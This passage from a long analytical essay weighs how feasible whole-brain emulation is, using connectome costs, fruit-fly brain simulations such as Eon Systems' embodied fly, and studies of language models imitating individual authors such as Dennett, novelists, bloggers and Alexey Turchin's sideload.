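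The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. Correcting these mistakes has been the most expensive part of the work. The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution is a cubic millimetre of cortex containing about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them. At the experts' rate of 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

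Google Research's tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces this work by a factor of about 80. Its neural network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, rejects joins that would produce an implausibly shaped neuron. If the same reduction held for a whole human brain, the work would still take nearly 4 billion hours, or almost two million people working full-time for a year. The nonprofit E11 Bio hopes to make tracing mistakes easier to avoid by giving every neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour. Neurons have to make these proteins while alive, which is much easier to arrange in a mouse than in a human donor.

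### How close the mouse is

A complete mouse brain would be the first real test of these methods on a mammal. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping one would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks it possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in the essay Schons puts the price in the "low hundreds of millions". Nearly all of the difference comes from Schons expecting software to do the proofreading.

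The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, out of roughly 70 million in the whole brain. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a full wiring diagram by 2033. A memo by djbinder gives about four years for 20 electron microscopes to scan a whole mouse brain. This must be a projection, although the memo describes the scan as already done, because the memo also states that no mouse connectome exists.

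Schons's estimate is plausible, given how quickly the software has improved, but no one has carried out the procedure it describes from start to finish on a mammal's brain. Extrapolating from the mouse to the human also multiplies any error by about a thousand.

### What it costs to run

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. Schons explains that the team had no connectome, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of a team member's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show a cell. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

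Liz Dueweke of the Allen Institute describes a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A mouse connectome to check it against is still years away. Computing power has advanced faster than the data, and the number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of how close it is to a brain.

A faithful simulation would need more computing power than Fudan's did. In the more realistic of two scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, each neuron has five compartments, and the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each synapse then takes about 80,000 operations per second, so 170 trillion synapses take 1.4 × 10¹⁹, which would occupy about 200,000 H100s. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so over 99.9 percent of these updates happen when no signal has arrived. A program that updates a synapse only when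 a signal arrives avoids most of that work.

Memory then becomes the limit, because every synapse has to be stored whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, the synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. djbinder estimates that the extra information needed for learning would roughly double this, and that storing some of the numbers less precisely would bring it back to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so that is about 44,000 chips. The memo's central figure is 20,000, at a cost of

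20,000 chips × $2 per chip-hour = $40,000 per hour

or about $350 million a year. The full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and the low and central figures assume that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. It seems risky for an emulation of a particular person, since a faint memory may well depend on weak synapses. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number required, however. The Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so the same data would fit on fewer than a third as many.

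More chips would not make the emulation think much faster, because all of them have to finish each step and exchange signals before any can begin the next. djbinder calculates that this limits an emulation to about five times human speed.

### The rules that the scan leaves out

Even a perfect scan can't run without functionalization, which means adding the rules for how neurons and synapses behave. The rules for signals over milliseconds are well tested. The difficult ones are the slower rules for plasticity, which cover changes such as the brain growing new synapses and removing old ones over days and weeks.

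Following a synapse for a week requires imaging it repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods that show synapses clearly destroy the tissue the first time they are used. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, though they may not behave as they would in a brain.

Recording the activity of living brains helps with the fast rules, but current methods miss most neurons. No one has recorded every neuron at once in any animal. The best attempt in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, captured half of them for a few minutes. Optical methods can record about a million neurons in a mouse, 20 times a second. Schons calculates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion data points per second, 860,000 times as many. He expects whole-brain recording in mammals to stay out of reach for some time. Laboratories would therefore have to infer how a human neuron behaves from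 its shape and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

The slow rules would need their own experiments. djbinder proposes growing neurons of a known type, stimulating them in a set way, preserving them after a set time and reading out their chemistry. The readout kills the cell, so each measurement would show a single moment. Each would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheapest scan.

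Nobody knows how many recordings it would take to learn the rules by which the brain's synapses change. Neuroscientists worked out the classic rule for one type of synapse, which depends on the order in which two neurons fire, from about a hundred recordings. But the human brain has somewhere between a hundred and a thousand types of neuron, and nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one.

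This is why functionalization may turn out harder than scanning. We know roughly how much work the scan involves, though it is huge, but nobody knows how much functionalization will take. Functionalization mostly needs doing only once, however, because most of what distinguishes two people is probably in their wiring and the rules are largely common to everyone, much as a base language model is common to every person model built from it.

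Small errors in the rules could still matter a great deal. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. All of these leave the wiring diagram mostly unchanged. djbinder therefore expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble the original person after years on some drug, recognisable but with altered moods, learning and personality. For the columnist's husband, this might be worse than having no emulation.

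Most forecasts avoid the problem by leaving plasticity out. The computing scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed exclude long-term plasticity, and their summary does not list plasticity among the features of a "minimal brain emulation". Schons counts plasticity among the essentials, but djbinder reads the late-2040s estimate as describing a brain whose connections cannot change. If that reading is right, the best-known date for human emulation is for an emulation that could not do the person's work.

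### Can engineers copy what they don't understand?

Hanson argued that engineers could port a brain the way they port old software, knowing only how each type of cell handles signals. The objection that they would still need to learn a lot about cells has since become more specific. In the 2023 dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg and others discussed a crash programme to upload human brains. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded on LessWrong with eight examples of why it would be so difficult to copy a brain without understanding it.

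While a baby breastfeeds, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This behavior can be described in one sentence, but researchers took decades to build model neurons that reproduce it, even though the real neurons are unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. In the model that succeeded, in 2008, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

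In another example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food. It won't avoid the food if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely reason in two chemical processes inside neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that assumed a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of data from these cells.

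An emulated columnist doesn't much need an aversion to bad oysters, but Byrnes suspects that similar mechanisms have more important effects, such as making an idea easier to recall if someone was thinking about it three hours ago.

The brain also has many different kinds of parts. Some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, with one of the three wired backwards. Instead of just letting ions into the cell, many receptors set off chains of reactions that can change almost anything about it, including which genes are active. Gene activity also changes over hours in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

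Hanson's approach works best if the brain has few kinds of component and a great many circuit designs made from them. Byrnes thinks there may be about as many of one as of the other. The brain can't have more than a few thousand circuit designs, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body, and it may have just as many peculiar kinds of cell. If so, studying the cells without asking what they do would save no work.

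Byrnes's most familiar example is the worm. Neuroscientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't reproduce everything it does. The best simulation so far, BAAIWorm, crawls but can't learn. The worm is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the difficulty has been collecting the data. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings almost twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow. A larger animal that keeps still can be easier to record.

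The more serious difficulty is finding the fault when an emulation goes wrong. People who knew the original person could at least tell engineers how the emulation should behave. Suppose the emulated columnist is listless and can't finish a sentence. Her editor would know at once that something was wrong, but not whether the fault was in a receptor, a type of glial cell or the scan. Somebody who understood what each circuit was for would have a much better idea where to look.

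This removes much of the advantage Hanson claimed for emulation, that engineers could skip the science. It doesn't show that emulation is impossible, and Byrnes is as keen as anyone to get a human connectome.

### How much AI would speed this up

The strongest objection to all these estimates is that they assume humans will do the research, when AI could do most of it. AI will obviously do some of it, including designing experiments, writing better simulation software, and tracing and proofreading neurons. Tracing and proofreading are digital work, and djbinder expects general AI to make them essentially free. Schons accepts that AI will enormously speed up parts of the research, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

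Suppose general AI arrived tomorrow and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment. The memo's estimates for the remaining steps are:

| Step | Main constraint | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and checking the neurons' rules | Neurons take 1 to 3 months to mature | 3 to 12 months |
| Scanning and emulating a mouse | Tissue preparation, repeated after each failure | 2 to 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | Tissue preparation and the number of microscopes | 2 to 4 months |

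The steps mostly have to happen in this order. A mouse emulation can't test anything until the rules are roughly right, and nobody should scan a person before the mouse emulation works. The scan destroys the brain, so a laboratory that later finds it didn't stain an important protein can't scan that brain again. The times add up to 7 to 20 months. djbinder estimates about six months at best and thinks it could easily take over a year.

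A much more capable AI might get around some of these limits. It seems unlikely to find a way to scan a living brain, because MRI can't resolve anything close to the size of a synapse, and light scatters too much to show anything deeper than about a millimetre into the tissue. Replacing the experiments on neurons with simulations is more promising. At present, simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single synapse-sized compartment takes about 2,400 hours on one processor core, and a useful virtual measurement would cost at least $20,000, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. But AI could make the software far more efficient, while it can do little to lower the price of growing a cell.

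The time neurons take to mature may also be less of a constraint than the memo assumes. Surgeons already remove mature human neurons during epilepsy operations, and laboratories can keep some of them alive for a while, though not millions of them.

General AI could bring emulation much sooner than Schons expects. If general AI arrived in 2032, a determined project might emulate a human brain by 2034, around fifteen years ahead of the late 2040s. Emulation would still come second, and someone would have to be willing to pay for it. Current spending is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

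Checking an emulation might take longer than producing it. An emulation with faulty plasticity could behave perfectly for a week, then behave less and less like the person over the following year, and the only sure way to find out is to run it for that long. At five times human speed, a simulated year would take about ten weeks and, at $40,000 an hour, cost about $70 million.

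## The fruit fly brain as a test of emulation

Checking an emulated human would be slow and expensive, but biologists can easily compare a simulated fruit fly with living ones. Work on emulating whole adult brains has also not yet gone beyond the fruit fly. In 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presented the FlyWire project's connectome, which covers about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from one female.

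In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier release of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a simulation of the whole brain. They didn't train it on fly behaviour, and they adjusted only one parameter to make it work.

### The same equation for every neuron

The simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are about the simplest model of a neuron that fires. Each one adds up its input, leaks some of it away, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe it:

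dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) ÷ 20 ms

dg/dt = −g ÷ 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input it has recently received. The first equation makes the voltage follow the input and drift back to rest without it. The second makes the input fade within a few milliseconds. When another neuron fires, its signal arrives 1.8 ms later and changes g:

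change in g = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

The sign is plus if the sending neuron excites its targets and minus if it inhibits them. If v passes −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and does not respond to any input for 2.2 ms.

A resting neuron therefore needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, the voltage rises by only about a sixth of the change in g. A single spike from one neuron could make another fire only if about 160 synapses connected them. Most connections have a few synapses, so a neuron usually fires only when many signals arrive close together.

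The wiring diagram supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. Software predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images, and the transmitter determined whether the neuron excited or inhibited others. All other settings, including the firing threshold, the timing and the strength of each synapse, were the same for every neuron. The model ignores the neurons' shapes, and its neurons stay silent until stimulated.

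Most of the constants came from earlier research on flies. The exception was the 0.275 mV, which Shiu and colleagues set so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

### Testing the predictions in living flies

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the part of the brain that controls feeding. For each type, Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which red light made those neurons fire. They shone the light on ten flies and checked whether they extended the proboscis. In the simulation, they stimulated the same neurons and checked whether MN9 fired.

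The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 percent. But only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 positive ones are more impressive, since a type picked at random would have had a 13 percent chance of working.

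Of the 164 predictions the team could compare with experiments, 91 percent were correct. Without the 106 from the feeding test, 84 percent were correct.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work suggested that taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to salt. The model predicted that they would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from extending its proboscis to strong sugar. Both predictions were correct. The model also simulated two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Those counts suggest that both groups should activate it, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that seem to cancel its effect.

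These results depend on the real wiring. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation when the strengths were correct.

The model did worse with neurons that work by inhibition, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent does nothing. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which flies need to extend the proboscis to sugar. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act over long distances, the flies behaved much as they do when Usnea can't fire. A map of synapses doesn't show such signals.

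### Who moved the legs?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly with a body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. The announcement, which Human Progress published as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, attributed these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits.

The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 ms, the program converts the body's sensory input into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads a few output neurons to set the body's movements. Most of these output neurons are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the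 legs and wings. Eon used only a handful of the more than a thousand descending neurons in a fly.

| Behaviour | From the brain model | From the body software |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | One type of descending neuron sets the speed | Trained controllers move the legs |
| Turning | Two types of descending neuron set the direction | Trained controllers move the legs |
| Grooming | Descending neurons start it | A controller moves the front legs |
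| Feeding | MN9 fires | The virtual body carries out the feeding movement |

The brain model therefore determined when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but engineers had trained the controllers to imitate how real flies move. They also chose by hand how sharply the fly should turn for a given firing rate. A model of the fly's visual system was also running, but Eon Systems calls its signals "decorative" because they had little effect on behaviour.

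RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026) quotes Eon's founder, Michael Andregg, claiming 91 percent "behavioral accuracy". Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the fly with a body. The 91 percent figure matches the share of the 164 predictions that were correct in 2024, when the model had no body. The announcement's 95 percent figure for the earlier model matches the result of the feeding test. Neither figure measures how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

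Two weeks after the video came out, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted a reply. They connected a roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly body through a network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might have produced Eon's walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, telling the magazine that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

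This criticism is right about walking but less convincing about feeding, where shuffling the wiring had already made the model fail. Wiring also matters when a network is trained. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the fly connectome as the layout of a network and trained it to control a fly's body. This network needed less training than networks with other layouts. The wiring therefore seems to be a good starting point for learning to walk, but the result doesn't show whether it could produce walking without training.

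### Taking away the trained controllers

FlyWire's map ends at the neck, but the neurons that move the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male's brain and nerve cord together. The final version of the map, released in September 2026, has 166,700 neurons and about 124 million synapses. Another map, BANC, covers the same regions in a female. With these maps, researchers can connect simulated motor neurons directly to a virtual body.

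In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated the female's nervous system with Shiu's constants. They first tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and seven met criteria they had set in advance. Several others worked only in part, or only once the team added something the map lacked, such as background activity. They then gave the model a body and placed it in arenas with obstacles and odour sources. It reached 95 percent of the sources, compared with 18 percent when its connections were rewired at random.

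The fly's navigation depended on a handwritten rule in the program, which compared the odour on the left and right and calculated the turn. The connectome supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge this, and *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) tested how much the rule mattered in a rebuilt version of their fly. The rebuilt fly reached an average of 22.8 out of 32 sources with the rule and 1.9 without it, which was no better than wandering at random. When Muñoz Arias kept the rule but fixed the attractiveness at a constant value, a fly with shuffled wiring did about as well as one with the real wiring.

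In Muñoz Arias's own simulations of both nervous systems, sugar made the flies extend the proboscis, and their legs resisted a push. But neither fly could stand up or walk on six legs. Without a trained flight controller, a fly in flight tipped over within a quarter of a second.

The wiring does account for parts of walking. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and compared them with dozens of rewired versions. Many of the rewired circuits produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones, so we can learn little about the wiring from rhythm alone. The real circuits were much better at alternating opposing muscles. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, one fly's circuits scored 0.31 and the best rewired version scored 0.14.

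Muñoz Arias suggests three reasons why these parts don't produce walking. The number of synapses is an imperfect guide to a connection's strength, the virtual body may be wrong, and the model lacks plasticity, most electrical connections and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. The electrical connections matter in at least one case. In Minnick's model, a large neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump couldn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until the team added an electrical connection by hand.

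### A fly with no past

A real fly reacts differently when it is hungry or aroused, or has recently mated. Eon's fly largely lacks such internal states and can't learn. Researchers have started to add learning to other simulations. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, allowed one type of connection in the FlyWire model to change, the type where flies store memories of odours. After 30 pairings of an odour with simulated punishment, the neurons that promote approach fired 0.3 times a second in response to that odour, down from 11.3. Their response to an odour that wasn't paired with punishment changed little. The model then learned to avoid a second odour and largely kept the first memory.

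Asis had to add a lot by hand, including the learning rule and the punishment signal. To stop the model from confusing odours, Asis also reversed the effect of 44 neurons and made another set of connections eight times stronger. Minnick and colleagues had a similar problem. In their unmodified model, about two-thirds of the neurons that encode odours fired even when there was no odour. In a living fly, only 5 to 10 percent respond to any one odour. As a result, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour even when it was punished without that odour present.

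These memories were also new. Nobody has recovered a memory that the scanned fly formed while alive, or compared any of these models with the animal it came from. Shiu's experiments used other living flies, bred for the purpose, so the 91 percent measures how well the model predicts flies in general, much as a base language model can predict what a typical dairy farmer would write.

A direct test of whether emulation preserves an individual's memories would be to train one fly to avoid an odour that flies normally like, scan its brain, and see whether the simulation avoids the odour too. A simulation of an untrained fly should still approach it.

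Current maps may not be accurate enough for it. The male and female simulations behaved differently in several ways. For example, the male's escape neurons signalled takeoff in response to a looming object, but the female's did not. Muñoz Arias traced some differences to the wiring but could not tell whether the cause was sex, individual variation or mistakes in the maps. The mistakes can be large. In the female map, each odour-encoding neuron has about 37 outgoing links on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly. In Asis's simulation, learning two odours weakened the changeable connections by an average of only 2.8 percent. The change was probably concentrated in the neurons that responded to those odours, but it could still be very hard to find among errors of that size.

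### What the roundworm shows

Neuroscientists mapped the roundworm's wiring forty years ago, but no one has yet produced a complete emulation of the animal. It has only 302 neurons, so neither scale nor computing power can explain the delay. Even BAAIWorm covers only one type of behaviour, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) stresses that the model is not a complete digital twin.

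Part of the problem is that the wiring doesn't reliably show how activity will spread. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings from living worms in which anatomy alone poorly predicted which neurons would respond to a signal. One reason is that some chemical signals bypass synapses, as Usnea's seem to.

A similar approach probably works so well in the fly's much larger brain because the fly tests were easier than the worm tests. Most of the fly tests concerned short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, with known neurons at both ends, whereas the worm recordings tested how signals spread through most of the nervous system. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly on circuits that rely heavily on chemical signals outside synapses. A human emulation would need those circuits too, since moods and motivation depend on them.

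### From a fly to a person

A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so

86,000,000,000 ÷ 139,000 ≈ 620,000

times as many as the fly's. The gap in synapses is wider, at about 3.4 million times. A mouse is roughly 500 flies by number of neurons, and a human is roughly 1,200 mice. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That seems very unlikely without a mouse connectome.

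Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to simulating the fly brain. Shiu's simulation took about five minutes on one processor thread to model each second of brain activity, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running the larger male nervous system on a single programmable chip.

Testing a human emulation would be much harder. Shiu's team could breed flies in which light activated one chosen type of neuron, and could find the same neurons in the connectome. Nobody can breed people for such experiments, so engineers would have to check most of the emulation indirectly, by comparing its behaviour with the person's or by testing its rules in animals.

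Even so, the fly results are more encouraging for emulation than Byrnes's examples suggest. A model that treats all kinds of neurons alike made correct predictions about feeding and grooming that surprised biologists. It should have failed if each kind needed its own detailed rules. Engineers may therefore be able to get the brain's fast circuits roughly right without years of research on each type of cell. But the behaviours tested mostly last no more than a few seconds and barely depend on what the fly has learned, so they reveal little about the slower rules that matter most for memory.

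Statistical models of individual people are clearly better tested than brain emulations as copies of a particular individual, because researchers can compare a model's answers with the person's own. No emulation has passed an equivalent test for any animal, including a fly or a worm.

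## Models built from one author's writing

Prolific authors are the best case for person models because few other people leave so much text. If fifteen books aren't enough to model someone, a few years of email probably aren't either. Developers have now built models of philosophers, novelists, bloggers and a scientist who died in 2022. The best of these models write very much like the person, but there is far less evidence that they think like the person, and most of the tests could not have shown whether they do.

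### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. These contained about 3 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), roughly one and a half times as much text as the columnist left. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, taking four answers from the model to each question without picking the best ones. Judges then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

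Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work identified his own answer 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time, and the team had predicted that the experts would be right 80 percent of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while members of the public did little better than chance.

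It is tempting to read 51 percent as a coin toss, but the experts were choosing among five answers. The model's four answers shared the other 49 percent, or about 12 percent each, so experts chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as any one imitation. If the same preference held with only two answers to choose from, they would find the real one about four times in five:

51 ÷ (51 + 12.25) ≈ 0.81

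The model did not pass as Dennett among people who knew his work, although it came closer than its makers expected. They cautioned that a model can write like Dennett without sharing his views.

### Imitating prize-winning authors

GPT-3 is now several generations old. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both groups imitated 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage, and the models worked from the same instructions. The writers could take as long as they liked to write up to 450 words.

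For each of 30 living authors, the team also bought the complete works as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on them. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. They left the passages the test was based on out of the training data.

Judges compared a human imitation with an AI one without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which judges chose the AI imitation.

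| Judges | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29 | 74 |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27 | 58 |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51 | 80 |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57 | 70 |

The study's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. (The percentages for prompting come from working backwards from them.) For trained writers judging the fine-tuned models' style, the ratio is 8.16. It divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human:

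(0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.26 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 8.1

In plain terms, the AI won about three comparisons in four.

Some of the improvement came from removing habits of AI writing that had nothing to do with the author. An AI detector called Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers tended to reject the prompted excerpts that scored highest on the detector, partly because those excerpts were full of clichés. The writers may have objected more to a passage sounding like AI than to it not sounding like Atwood.

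The costs that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply training sets of about 1 to 11 million tokens, and the models trained on the larger sets did no better. The columnist's archive, at about 2 million tokens, would fall within that range. This supports the data assumption, at least for style.

But the fine-tuned models only had to beat other imitators, which is easier than passing for the author. The instructions also specified what should happen in each passage, so the models didn't have to predict what the author would choose to write.

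### Ordinary writers

Prize-winning authors are also unusual because a language model has probably been trained on their work, and on a good deal written about them, before anyone fine-tunes it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 less famous people who wrote news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a neutral summary of another piece by the same person, then generated its own version of that piece. A program trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author compared this version with the original.

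GPT-4o's imitations passed 95 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for email, but only 64 percent for forum posts and 19 percent for blogs. Samples of the journalist's writing contributed little to the news score, since GPT-4o passed 93 percent of the time without them. For blogs, samples raised the pass rate from 8 to 19 percent. Using ten samples instead of two changed the results very little.

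Newer models have had similar trouble. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models from around the end of 2025 on the 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was most consistent. Each model read three of a person's reviews and wrote one about a different kind of product. For five of the models, at most 2.5 percent of these reviews were close enough to count as the reviewer's own work.

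Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5 percent, but it copied a lot. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini produced the same sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". It reproduced about 700 sentences word for word, whereas the reviewers themselves had repeated only 58 from one group of their reviews in another. A prompt that forbade copying barely reduced the number. By contrast, Chakrabarty and colleagues found very little overlap between their fine-tuned models' output and the originals.

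*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) offers an explanation for why prompting does so badly. The study covered 50 bloggers and used a program that scores how likely two sets of texts are to share an author.

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two sets by the same blogger | 0.76 |
| Sets by two different bloggers | 0.63 |
| A blogger and the best imitations of that blogger | 0.51 |
| Imitations of two different bloggers | 0.86 |

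The imitations resembled their target bloggers less than the bloggers resembled each other, and the imitations were all very similar. The model's own style overrode the style it was meant to copy. Sawant's main model was fairly small, and a larger one might do better. But Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found that GPT-4o's imitations also failed to pass as the target author's writing when tested with authorship verification software, whichever prompting technique they tried.

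AI might also be able to imitate authors who aren't famous. The four studies don't rule this out, because none tried fine-tuning and most of their prompts contained no more than a few thousand words by the person. Fine-tuning removed the AI's habits when it imitated novelists, so it might do the same for a blogger who had written enough.

### Turchin's model of himself

Alexey Turchin, by contrast, wrote much of the record for his sideload specially. Turchin and Sitelew sort facts about a person by how much they affect everyday behaviour. Core facts, such as someone's age, native language and close friends, shape almost everything they say. A few hundred of these go in the main prompt. Long-term memories, such as the name of a literature teacher, matter only when somebody asks about them, so they go in a separate file that the model can search. Historical facts appear in the records, but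 the person has often forgotten them. Turchin and Sitelew use them only to find further useful facts.

They keep these apart because everything in a language model's prompt affects its output, so a trivial memory that ends up among the core facts will keep coming up in conversation.

The prompt opens with a "prompt-loader", a set of about 30 rules that would work for anybody. The rules specify where the model should look for facts and require it to reason before it answers. The model must also write out the character's private thoughts, actions and surroundings, as well as their speech. The loader then puts the character in a situation, preferably an ordinary day. Turchin found that little of the personality came through in dramatic situations, such as when the character had just been resurrected.

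By the summer of 2024, the file of core facts had grown to about 300,000 tokens and the memory file, mostly 15 years of diaries, to about 800,000. Turchin estimated that the model got 70 percent of facts right, captured 20 percent of his manner, and had almost no ability to produce original insights.

The 70 percent mostly measures recall of what Turchin had put in the files. He asked about topics like kindergarten, university and particular friends, and he acknowledges that he knew which questions to expect and had already written down the answers. He estimates that the files held about 1,000 pages of memories out of the 10,000 he could have written given enough time. Questions about the other 9,000 pages would have been much harder, and would have better tested whether the model could infer facts that weren't in the files.

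Turchin judged the model's style by reading each answer and deciding whether it sounded like him. He also showed samples to two friends. He tested for insight by asking the model for interesting tweets, but the results were usually banal. He suggests posting such tweets to see whether anyone responds, though most tweets by humans would get no response either.

The model's mistakes are more informative than the scores. It made Turchin cruder and more aggressive than he is, probably because the base model's stereotypes of men of his age and nationality overrode the information in his files. When the questions got difficult, it tended to revert to an ordinary AI assistant and show knowledge that Turchin doesn't have. Today's models are much better at using long prompts, which should reduce the stereotyping. But they also contain much more knowledge that they would have to leave out when playing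 one person.

### Rebuilding Igor Kiriluk

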